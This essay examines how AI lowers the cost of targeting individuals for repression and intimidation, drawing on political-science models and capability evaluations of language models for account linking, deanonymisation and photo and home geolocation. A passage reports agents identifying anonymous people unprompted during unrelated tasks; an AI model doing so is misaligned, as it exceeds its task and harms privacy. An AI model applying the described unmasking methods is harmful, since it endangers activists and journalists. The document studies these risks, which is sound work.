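# Cheap targeted coercion as an AI harm distinct from mass casualties

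## What targeted coercion is and how it differs from mass-casualty harm

Targeted coercion is the use or threat of harm against chosen people to punish, silence or control them, or to control others who see what happened to them. Governments, armed groups and private individuals all practise it. Much of the expense has always been labour, because people had to read the letters, follow the suspects and make the threatening calls. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that work, which raises the question of whether governments and others turn to force and threats more readily when each target costs less to reach. The damage is also hard to count because it is spread across many small acts. Much of the worry about AI instead concerns mass-casualty harm, in which a single event or campaign, such as an engineered pandemic, kills or injures many people at once.

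Targeted coercion comes in three forms. The bluntest is armed force, such as a missile strike on a particular commander or the assassination of a mayor. The second is state repression, in which a government surveils, questions, arrests or tortures people within its power, or quietly takes away their jobs or passports. Repression can also cross borders, when a government intimidates its exiles. The third is personal intimidation, which doesn't require a state. For example, an extortionist may threaten to publish private pictures, or a gang may let a witness know it has found her address.

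The definition is wide enough to include some things that few people object to, such as a court jailing a burglar, which harms a chosen individual to punish him. It fits ordinary battle badly, because a soldier who kills an enemy soldier usually wants to remove him from the fight, not to send a message. The troubling cases are those in which someone suffers for what she said, organised or refused to do, or because somebody mistook her for another person.

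### The targeting chain

Armies use the term "kill chain" for finding a person, pinpointing their location and then acting. "Targeting chain" is a better name, since the act may be an arrest or a phone call.

Suppose 20,000 people march through a capital against a rise in fuel prices, and the security service wants to find whoever organised it. Its officers look at who posted and shared the call to march, go through footage and ask their informers until they have a shortlist, and eventually they identify one woman, a schoolteacher. They use registers, phone records and perhaps a man in a parked car to find out where she lives and when she is likely to be there. Then they might arrest her, speak to her headmaster or ring her mother. Within a week the other organisers have heard about it and nobody books the buses for the next march, which is the result the service wanted.

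AI helps most with finding targets, which requires going through far more material than officers can read or watch. Software can transcribe and translate calls, match a face in a crowd to an identity photograph, group accounts that seem to belong to the same circle, and rank the results. Locating the teacher takes less AI, because looking someone up in a population register or a phone company's records is ordinary computing. In the final step of this example, two officers knock on a door, which takes no AI unless the service decides to send threats written by a language model. The pattern looks similar for violent groups. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists reconnaissance, translation and target research among the tasks AI can support, and notes that untrained attackers still frequently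 fail at the violence itself.

The final step also uses less AI than popular accounts tend to suggest. Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to the country's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but people still fly most of them remotely. One sign of this is the spread of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that is useful mainly because it connects them to a pilot without a radio signal that the enemy could jam. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). But on 2 December 2026 Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target with no operator (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

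### Selective and indiscriminate repression

The security service in the example could instead have arrested every young man near the square, or cut off the district the marchers came from. In *The Logic of Violence*, a study of civil wars, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) made the choice between selective and indiscriminate violence central to his theory. He calls violence selective when those who use it try to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when they rely on guilt by association and punish a family, a village or a nation. Because intentions are hard to see, in practice he looks at whether the targeting is personal or collective. The targeting was collective in occupied Athens, where more than once a German patrol went to the spot where a German soldier had died, arrested the first fifty people who came down the street and shot them.

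Kalyvas thinks selective violence controls people better than indiscriminate violence because it "personalizes threats". If an occupier shoots people at random, obeying him makes no one safer, and joining the resistance may even be the safer course. If he shoots only those who help the resistance, everyone else has a reason not to help. Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, because nobody has made the controlled comparisons that would prove it, and he limits it to civil wars. Random terror may work well enough for a dictator when frightened people have no rival to turn to.

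In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2004) argues that armed groups use indiscriminate violence, such as massacring a village, mainly because it takes far fewer resources than picking out the guilty. It is likelier where resources and information are low. As he writes in his book, "one cannot discriminate without the information to discriminate". A Filipino who saw the US Army at work in the early twentieth century called it a "blind giant", strong enough to destroy its enemy but unable to find him.

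The need for information has therefore limited selective repression, and Kalyvas describes where armed groups got it. Photographs and captured documents took technical skill to obtain and were hard to interpret, and torture tended to produce false confessions. Informers were more useful. They were usually neighbours, rivals and relatives who told an armed group whom to look for. Kalyvas cites an estimate that informers supplied over two-thirds of the intelligence that the British authorities had on the Irish Republican Army. But informers also lie to settle private scores, and they keep quiet when they fear revenge from the victim's family. Kalyvas therefore expects selective killing to cluster where one side has dominant but incomplete control of an area, and to be rare where two sides share control evenly, because nobody there dares to inform.

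Kalyvas ranked material traces below human informants, but his evidence came from wars in which most civilians left few traces. AI could change that ranking, because smartphones leave traces all day and software has become good at reading them. If these traces can replace information from neighbours, a security service can target people selectively even where nobody will talk to it. It might then arrest suspects where it would once have shelled a village, which would save lives, or it might arrest people it would once have left alone. Kalyvas's cases don't show which is more likely.

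### How the two harms differ

A single act of targeted coercion, such as an arrest, has one direct victim or a handful, while an engineered pandemic may have millions. But acts of targeted coercion are more frequent. A security service can detain people every night for years, while CSIS observes that most terrorist organisations have historically shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

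Far more people are also able to carry out targeted coercion. Turning a pathogen into a weapon takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill that can't be learned by reading, and CSIS still considers these major obstacles even for groups with AI to help them. Frightening one person may take no more than a phone number. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and considers even small improvements important because lone actors are already dangerous.

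A massacre makes the news, but a single arrest usually does not. Kalyvas notes that indiscriminate violence is so much easier to see than selective violence that observers tend to think it more common. Yet coercion cannot be wholly secret, because a threat deters only people who hear of it. The teacher's colleagues know exactly what happened to her, but the journalists abroad, courts and researchers compiling statistics who might have counted her case with several thousand others do not. This is diffuse harm, meaning harm spread over many separate acts, each too small to draw attention or trigger a legal duty.

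The most basic difference is how the harm works. The harm of a pandemic is the illness and deaths, which would be just as bad if nobody ever learned that someone had caused them. Mass killing can also be aimed at an audience, as when terrorists kill to frighten the living, but with targeted coercion, influencing the audience is very often the whole purpose. The teacher may be home unhurt in two days, and the buses still go unbooked. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or activity because they fear surveillance or punishment. A count of deaths and injuries doesn't include this harm. The effect also doesn't depend on the service having caught the right woman. Kalyvas points out that an armed group can seize isolated individuals more or less at random, and the effect is the same as long as the public believes the group had its reasons.

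### Where the line blurs

Killings of one or a few people at a time can add up to a massacre. To show that selective violence can be massive in scale, Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half, or about nine a day on average. Hardly any of those killings would have counted as a mass-casualty event by itself, so rules that apply only once deaths reach some number would have missed nearly all of them.

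Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns of the same problem of scale with autonomous weapons, which he defines, following the United Nations, as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. *Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) argues that a million Kalashnikovs kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a state behind them. A million small autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. The officers who come to the teacher's door can at least take a bribe or feel ashamed, but Russell adds that autonomous weapons would be "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy", which would also suit them to repression.

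In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film aimed at diplomats and the public. In it, a chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. According to Zachary Kallenborn's account for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the executive claims that $25 million worth of the drones can wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use them against members of the US Congress and student activists. The same device can therefore be used for assassination or mass killing, depending on how many are bought. Russell (2022) later wrote that such weapons differ from nuclear ones because a conflict can escalate from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand with "no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed". Kallenborn concluded that governments should class armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons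 of mass destruction, because a swarm can exceed any casualty figure a definition uses.

Russell calls these weapons selective, but Kalyvas uses the word differently. Russell's examples include a swarm that kills all the males between 12 and 60 in a city and one that kills every member of a religious group. Each drone would target one person precisely, but the attackers would choose their victims crudely, without asking what any of them had done. On Kalyvas's definition, that violence is indiscriminate.

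Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the film *Slaughterbots* failed as an argument. In an op-ed that CNAS (2017) excerpted, he called it science fiction. He argued that armies find countermeasures to every weapon, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. Russell and three co-authors replied. Scharre then wrote in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agreed on what was technically feasible could still disagree sharply about its effects, because those depend on politics and institutions as much as on engineering. Nine years after the film, drones carry out most of the strikes in a large war, mostly with human pilots, and no swarm has emptied a city, which is roughly what Scharre would have predicted. But his objection is much weaker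 for small attacks, because defenders can hang nets over a barracks or a parliament but can't protect a journalist walking home that way.

Small-scale attacks don't need autonomous weapons either. Russell said in an interview with Crowder (2017) that someone who wants only a few dozen drones "may as well" use human pilots, who were more effective at the time, and has to automate only when scaling up to tens of thousands. Attackers who wanted to kill or frighten a few chosen people were instead held back by the work of choosing and finding their targets and by the risk of being caught or blamed. Together these make up the cost per target, which is everything an actor must spend or risk to identify, locate and act against one person.

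## How a lower cost per target changes the decision to use force

Whether a lower cost per target leads to more coercion depends on what the actor stands to gain. Political scientists describe a state's choice to go to war as a comparison of gains and costs. In Sterbenz and Trager's *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (2019), a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it would win, exceeds the cost of the war. The same comparison works for one person. The actor goes ahead if

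pV > F + A + B

V is what the actor gains if the coercion works, and p is the chance that it does. F is the cost of finding the person, A is the cost of acting against them, and B is the expected cost of blame or retaliation. For the schoolteacher who organised a march, most of V comes from the marches that won't happen once other organisers hear about her arrest. A scandal that would cost the security service 10,000 but has a 2% chance of breaking adds 200 to B.

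The inequality shows who else becomes a target when one of the costs falls. Officers do not calculate it before going to someone's door, though, and they also act on orders, quotas and grudges.

### Which costs AI lowers

Because AI helps most with finding people, it lowers F more than A. Armed force is a partial exception. Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons reduce the human, financial and political costs of fighting all at once, because leaders who lose no soldiers face less anger at home. They add that these weapons are expensive to build but cheap to deploy. The same is probably true of surveillance software, so a government that buys a system to find bombers has already paid most of the cost of using it to look for journalists.

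The effect on B is less clear. James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist, notes in *Is Technology the Answer?* (2018) that most American drone strikes outside major battlefields were covert, which made blame hard to assign and limited scrutiny by legislators, courts and the press. That is an effect of secrecy as much as of technology. The strikes also still drew retaliation. Walsh links those in Pakistan to later terrorist attacks in Pakistani cities, so much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the strikes, and an actor's own B does not include that harm.

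The chance of success, p, could rise or fall. Better information should raise it, but software that picks the wrong person with high confidence lowers it, at least when the aim is to remove a particular organiser rather than only to frighten her friends.

### How many more people become worth targeting

Suppose the number of people worth targeting at cost c is proportional to c^(-a). This describes a population in which a few people matter a great deal to the actor and many matter a little. The larger a is, the faster the number of targets grows as the cost falls. A tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number by 10^a, which is about 3 if a = 0.5 and about 32 if a = 1.5.

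If AI makes analysts' labour ten times cheaper, the total cost per target falls by less than that because the other costs remain. Suppose reaching one person costs 1,000, of which 600 is analysts' labour and 400 is everything else, including the expected blame. Cutting the labour cost to 60 lowers the total to 460, a drop by a factor of about 2.2. At a = 1.5, the number of targets then rises about 3.2 times, compared with 32 times if the whole cost fell tenfold. Even if analysis were free, the cost would still be 400 and the number of targets would rise only about fourfold.

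These exponents are illustrative, and the right one could be lower. In *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks how much more readily countries go to war when war gets cheaper, and notes that such elasticities usually lie between zero and one. At a = 0.5, the bottleneck example gives only about 1.5 times as many targets. Elasticities for war may be a poor guide to those for arrests, though, because going to war is a rare, large decision, while a list of people to question can grow one name at a time.

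When the cost per target falls, the people added to the list are those the actor previously thought weren't worth the trouble. A security service that once pursued only the woman who organised a march now has reason to pursue whoever booked the buses, and then perhaps those who shared the announcement. A lower cost therefore changes who gets hurt as well as how many, and the added targets will tend to be the people who did least.

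Cheap labour also makes the remaining costs more important. If a court or a foreign government finds a way to add 250 to the expected cost of blame for each target, the number of targets falls by about 48% when the total cost per target is 460, compared with about 28% when it was 1,000 (both at a = 1.5). For the same reason, an actor who has automated the analysis gains more than before from finding a way to avoid blame.

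### When more acts mean more harm

Total harm is the number of acts multiplied by the average harm per act, so it rises only if the number of acts grows by a larger factor than the average harm falls. If acts increase 3.2 times, total harm rises unless the average act does less than about 31% as much harm as before.

A fall that large in the number of people harmed per operation is quite possible. Suppose a security service responds to unrest with ten round-ups a year and detains 200 young men each time, or 2,000 a year. If better information lets it arrest five organisers at a time instead, it would have to run 400 operations a year to detain as many people. Replacing the bombardment of a district with strikes on single houses might allow a similar increase in operations before as many people were harmed.

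Whether the new method reduces total harm depends on what it replaces, a question Ord thinks both sides of the drone debate neglect. He considers drones plausibly better for civilians than bombers, because they can fly lower and take more risks to get a good view. They might be worse than soldiers or police on the ground, who can check who someone is. If the actor would otherwise have done nothing, each new act adds to the total harm.

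Harm per operation has fallen fortyfold if one counts detentions, but it has risen if one counts the protests that people no longer dare to hold. The ten round-ups may have prevented no marches, whereas the arrests of organisers may prevent most of them.

Ord adds that the savings from a new weapon may be temporary, because war can become as expensive as before once the other side has the weapon too. This is some comfort to states that can arm themselves, but a journalist or a schoolteacher can't build her own surveillance service, although she may benefit from the same technology in other ways.

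### Whether people believe cheap threats

An actor whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. If three out of four people give way after a warning, a security service pays for an arrest only in the fourth case, and its average cost per target falls further. So it matters a lot whether people believe a threat that costs little to make.

Deterrence theorists have traditionally said that cheap threats aren't credible, because a country that is bluffing can make them too. During the Cold War the United States kept troops in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, because their deaths would have drawn America into the war. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, challenges this view. She divides cost into blood, treasure and political will, and argues that all three are low for drones. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million, for example,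 and a crewed F-22 fighter about ten times as much. In her view an expensive signal shows that a country is willing to start a fight, but not that it will keep going. She argues that a threat is more credible when a country can honestly say "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me."

Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States between 2015 and 2017. *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, a Stanford News article, reports her conclusion that costly threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones help a coercer sustain a long conflict, punish precisely and with certainty, and shift the relative costs of war onto the target. Experienced officers are better judges of this than undergraduates, but they were still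 answering questions in a classroom. Zegart's argument is about next-generation drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, used by a state whose opponent has none, so it doesn't cover quadcopters or even the Reaper.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in her book *Cheap Threats* that threats work less well when force is cheap. She found that American threats meant to make another state change course succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, when force had become cheaper for the United States. The comparison rests on 19 cases. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Todd Sechser says she was too generous in counting three Cold War cases as successes. Counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%, close to the later rate. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would doubt a country's willingness to do something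 cheap. His own explanation for the failures is that American force isn't cheap enough, because the United States can afford air strikes but not long ground wars. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi knew that the United States would not send troops to Libya because President Obama had said so.

Sterbenz and Trager offer a way to reconcile the two views. Cheap signals work when the opponent is too weak to make the war costly, because following through is easy. Against a strong opponent, the war would still be terrible however little the first strike costs, so states will still need costly signals. On this account, a security service's threat against one of its country's citizens is about as believable as a threat can be.

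Coercion requires a credible threat, but the target also has to believe that giving in will make her safer. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto's conclusion that armed drones are poor instruments for coercing terrorists, partly because constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to promise restraint. Kalyvas saw the same problem in random shootings. If a service can watch a former activist forever at almost no cost, she may reasonably doubt that it will ever leave her alone.

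### When technology helps both sides

The inequality treats V, the value of silencing an organiser, as fixed, but that value depends on how much trouble she could cause. Phones help a government follow people, but they also help people organise. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu (2020) built a game-theoretic model that includes both effects. The model covers preventive repression, which is anything a government does to stop opponents from organising, as opposed to firing on a crowd that has already gathered.

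In the model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort, d, to put into organising dissent. They choose at the same time, because neither can see clearly what the other is doing. More repression raises the chance, S, that the government stops the group before it gets going. If that fails, more effort by the group raises the chance, G, that it brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S) × G. It receives 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, the opposition receives the reverse, and each side subtracts the cost of its own effort. Better digital technology, t, lowers the cost of extra effort for both.

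In this model, the government represses more when it expects the opposition to work harder, while the opposition works less when it expects more repression. Better technology increases repression because repressing costs less and because the government expects organising to be easier. The opposition has reasons to work both more and less, since organising is easier but also more likely to fail.

Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with a simple version in which S = r and G = d, and the costs of effort are r²/2t and d²/2t. The government's best choice is then r = td, and the opposition's is d = t(1 − r). Solving the two together gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and d = t/(1 + t²), which produces these values:

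| Technology (t) | Repression (r) | Opposition effort (d) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Repression keeps rising as the cost per target falls. The government is in most danger when t, the level of technology, is about 0.58, and every improvement after that makes it safer. Dragu and Lupu describe this turning point as the level beyond which the opposition reduces its effort, but by their formulas its effort keeps growing until t = 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition works harder but is less and less likely to succeed.

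Repression rises even if the technology helps only the government or only the opposition. When it helps only the opposition, the government represses more because it has more to fear, but it ends up worse off and would rather block the technology. Dragu and Lupu conclude that governments that can allow some technologies and ban others are more likely to stay in power.

These results are deductions, and some of the assumptions are doubtful. In the model, more repression always improves the government's odds and discourages the opposition, so a wrongful arrest can't bring new people into the movement, although real repression sometimes does. The military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022), cites a Pakistani Taliban commander who claimed that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from victims' families. The commander had reasons to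 exaggerate, but if he was even partly right, repression can strengthen the opposition in a way the model leaves out. The model also treats the opposition as a single player, so it can't show which members the government would target. Finally, t stands for digital technology in general. Dragu and Lupu give the example of listening to everybody's landline calls, which would once have cost too much, and software that transcribes speech has since lowered that barrier.

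The worst violence tends to come after people have mobilised, so a government that prevents mobilisation may kill and torture less. Dragu and Lupu suggest that this could explain part of the recent decline in violent abuses, and they ask what to conclude "if no protester is shot because there are no protests". Counting only deaths would make this look like an improvement. For this reason, their article *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) urges analysts to pay more attention to preventive repression.

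They also reverse the meaning of t, so that it measures the strength of legal constraints that make repression more expensive. The model then predicts less preventive repression and more open dissent, which agrees with the calculation above with the added 250.

### The moral hazard argument and the duty to protect soldiers

In insurance, moral hazard means that people take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps apply the idea to armed drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (The Stone, 2013). They begin with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and starts doing things he would never have dared before. They argue that a state shouldn't kill people just because it can do so without losing troops. They also worry that precise weapons will make officials careless about whom they target. *As Drones Grown More Precise Their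 Targets Become Increasingly Vague* (Foreign Policy In Focus) quotes their contrast between precise weapons and loose terms such as "enemy combatant" and "contingent threat".

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, bases his case for drones on a commander's duty to soldiers. Olsthoorn quotes his principle of unnecessary risk, which says that a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. By this principle, it is wrong to send a pilot if a drone can do the job as well. Strawser therefore considers using drones an obligation, provided that the mission is just and that the drone doesn't make the soldier's conduct less just.

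The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Strawser asks how to carry out a given mission, while Kaag and Kreps ask whether cheap means change which missions leaders order. In terms of the break-even condition, Strawser holds the number of acts fixed and reduces the harm of each, while Kaag and Kreps expect the number to grow. Strawser's principle leaves room for their worry, because it requires the commander to choose means that don't "make the world worse".

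Strawser replies that the moral hazard argument proves too much, because every military technology lowers the cost of war for whoever has it. Ord agrees that the argument applies to all of them but doesn't think this refutes it. He writes that better battlefield medicine has probably led countries into more wars too, and he isn't sure that the lives it saves outweigh the additional wars. But because the argument is so general, moral hazard alone can't show that drones are worse than battlefield medicine. That requires estimating how many more acts of force there will be and what each does.

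Ord cites rough figures for Pakistan, compiled by Avery Plaw for 2004 to 2010. For each civilian killed, drones killed 17 intended targets, Pakistan's special forces killed 4 and its army killed 3. At those rates, drones could kill more than five times as many militants as the army for the same number of civilian deaths. If each strike had replaced an army operation, Strawser would have a strong case, since a fivefold increase in the killing of militants is a lot for moral hazard to cause.

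But many drone strikes did not replace another kind of attack. Olsthoorn points out that states can use drones where crewed aircraft are out of the question, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, and that drones kill more civilians than using no force at all. The ratios also depend on who counts as a militant, so Kaag and Kreps's complaint about vague terms matters here. If officials widen the category, more of the dead count as intended targets and the ratio improves, though nobody has been spared. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* (2016), the just war theorist Michael Walzer writes that American presidents relaxed the rules for using drones without public debate, and that low risk and little political backlash tempt states both to use drones more and to relax those rules.

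So the moral hazard argument is strongest for new acts and Strawser's for replacements, and a real campaign contains both. For repression at home, only the moral hazard argument applies, because Strawser's principle applies only when the goal is good and a soldier's life is at risk, and neither is true when officers arrest the schoolteacher.

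## What AI systems can now do to find, locate and strike a person

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is a rare attempt to measure how much of the work of finding a person a language model can now do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that much of what protects people from intelligence services is "not secrecy so much as cost". The information needed to find somebody is often online, on sale cheaply or already in an agency's files, and the expensive part was paying analysts to search it and connect the pieces. If models can do that, small groups without analysts could start finding people, and rich states could use data they collected but never read.

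Anthropic sells the models it tested, and it ends its report by arguing for policies that would hold back its Chinese competitors, so its figures need checking against other people's. Academic researchers have tested several of the same abilities. Anthropic tested the Claude models Sonnet 5, the stronger Opus 5, and two models from a more capable class, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It compared them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control, mainly Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

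### Finding the person

An analyst looking for the organiser of a march has to work out which accounts belong to the same person and which people matter. The organiser may use one name on Telegram and another on Instagram. Real data with known answers is hard to get, so Anthropic invented two protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, and had a model write posts for them in the style of WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. It made 200 tasks from these posts (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard), with more accounts and thinner evidence in the harder ones. The models being tested had to link the accounts and then sort the people behind them into targets, close associates of targets, and bystanders.

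Anthropic scored the answers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (P), the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that finds half of the correct links and proposes no wrong ones scores 0.67, and one that links everybody to everybody scores close to zero. Mythos Preview scored highest on both tasks. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best Claude models at linking accounts in the easy and medium cases, but it fell behind when the posts contained more noise and the fictional organisers hid more carefully.

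The median case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a person about 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes on average. Ten analysts reading for eight hours would get through 32 such cases, while one copy of the model would finish about 130 in 24 hours. A service that can pay for one copy can probably pay for several. Armies expect similar gains. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models could let the US military process five times as many targets a day.

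The 2.5 hours is an estimate of reading time, though. Anthropic did not give the cases to analysts, so nobody knows whether a person would have made fewer mistakes. The invented posts were repetitive and stilted in places. The company treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a forecast of how they would do on a real protest.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI has made it cheaper to watch people without changing which people governments target. A government could pursue the same kinds of people as before but many more of them, including lower-priority ones.

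### Putting names to anonymous writers

Linking two accounts is of little use if neither carries a real name. *Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from forum posts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced AutoProfiler, a team of AI agents (models that can take a series of steps on their own). The agents collect what a pseudonymous user has written on Reddit or Twitter and turn it into a profile.

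*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also automates looking up the name, which somebody previously had to do by hand. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then received a summary of each person's posts and searched the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

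Each of the agent's attempts to name the person behind a profile cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues think the same job could take a dedicated investigator hours. If it took three hours at $30 an hour, each profile would cost $90, more than 20 times the agent's cost per attempt. Acting against the person costs as much as before.

The researchers acknowledge that these people were unusually easy to name, since people who post a LinkedIn link aren't trying to hide who they are. In a larger search, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and had to find the same person's Hacker News account. When set so that nine out of ten of its answers were right, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. An older method, adapted from a well-known study that identified Netflix subscribers by their film ratings, found 0.1%. Extending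 the trend suggests the system would find about 45% among a million candidates, although that is a guess.

The more a person has written, the easier they are to identify. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match them, they matched 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This puts organisers at risk, because they can do little organising without writing to people.

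Most people are harder to identify from a single document. In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they use AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li of Northeastern University used a web-searching model to identify six of the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they put their names on their work. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 53, or about 4%. Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) verified 43, or about 3%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because researchers can't confirm a match for someone who left no public trace of the work described.

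To get around this, Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew, all of whom had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48% of them. Activists, journalists and local politicians are probably more like these people than like the average office worker, because they too have a public life to match against. So the identification rate may be well above the 4% for the people a government most wants to name, and well below it for someone like a nurse who once complained about the ministry.

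Removing names from a text does little to protect its author. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified, and masked names, places and organisations with standard software. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them, because ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a few dates were enough. Replacing the identifying details with false ones cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but an interview full of false details is of little use to a historian or a court. Blocking web access would not solve the problem either, as three open-weight models named between 15 and 28% of the 822 people from what they had learned in training.

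Agents sometimes identify people without being told to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent harmless-sounding analytical tasks on invented records, and in 16 of 20 cases it worked out who the anonymous person was. They also tested an agent on 40 real search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent reached ten identities that the researchers could confirm. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or lawsuits.

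Writing style may also help identify a person. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that combines measurements of style with a language model's assessment to suggest who wrote a text. The same agent advises writers on how to disguise their identity.

The researchers largely share Anthropic's view of cost. Ko and colleagues write that anonymity held up in the past because undoing it was expensive, not because it was impossible. Lermen and colleagues write that their system relies on clues a skilled investigator would also notice. One of Lermen's co-authors works at Anthropic, so this support isn't entirely independent, but Ko's group and Wen and Li have no such tie.

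### Locating the person

The next step is to locate the person. Anthropic showed its models 6,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and asked where the photographer had been standing. The models could not see the photographs' reliable location tags and had no search tools. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the correct location, and 23.7% were within 1 km.

Anthropic did not give people the same test. It took a human comparison from *PIGEON* (2023), which reports live matches between a photo-locating program and players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. Across 458 matches, the median error was 151 km for players in the top 0.01% and 1,714 km for players in the lower Gold Division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman skill with outdoor photographs. Street scenes are often featureless,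 which made the players' task harder, but players could also look around and move, which made it easier. Anthropic also excluded photographs that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, so the models would do worse on an ordinary person's camera roll.

Differences in world knowledge seem to explain much of the gap between models. One photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, but Sonnet 5 placed it in Wellington because New Zealand has a better-known Stag's Head.

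AI models have quickly become better at working out where a photograph was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but were 61% accurate on the sort of pictures people post on social media. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in which Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the language models (GIJN, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). Bellingcat ran the tests because investigators also need to locate photographs, often to establish where an atrocity happened.

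Anthropic also tested how well models could find a person's home from a week of posts. It used a collection of tweets from 2010 whose authors' locations were on record, replaced every username with a code, and kept the 1,697 people who posted mainly from one place. The models could use a search tool, but a monitor blocked any search that quoted a post. To check that the models hadn't memorised the collection, Anthropic gave them 185 of the codes with no posts attached, and none did better than someone who always guessed New York.

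The median error for the best model was 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York, so a week of posts tends to reveal a person's city but not their street. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had more or less said where they lived, by naming a dormitory, a street or a local venue. Another 17 gave indirect clues such as slang, sports teams and bus lines, and Anthropic attributed the other 23 to luck. Excluding the lucky guesses leaves 6.6%, and somebody using only one model would locate fewer people still.

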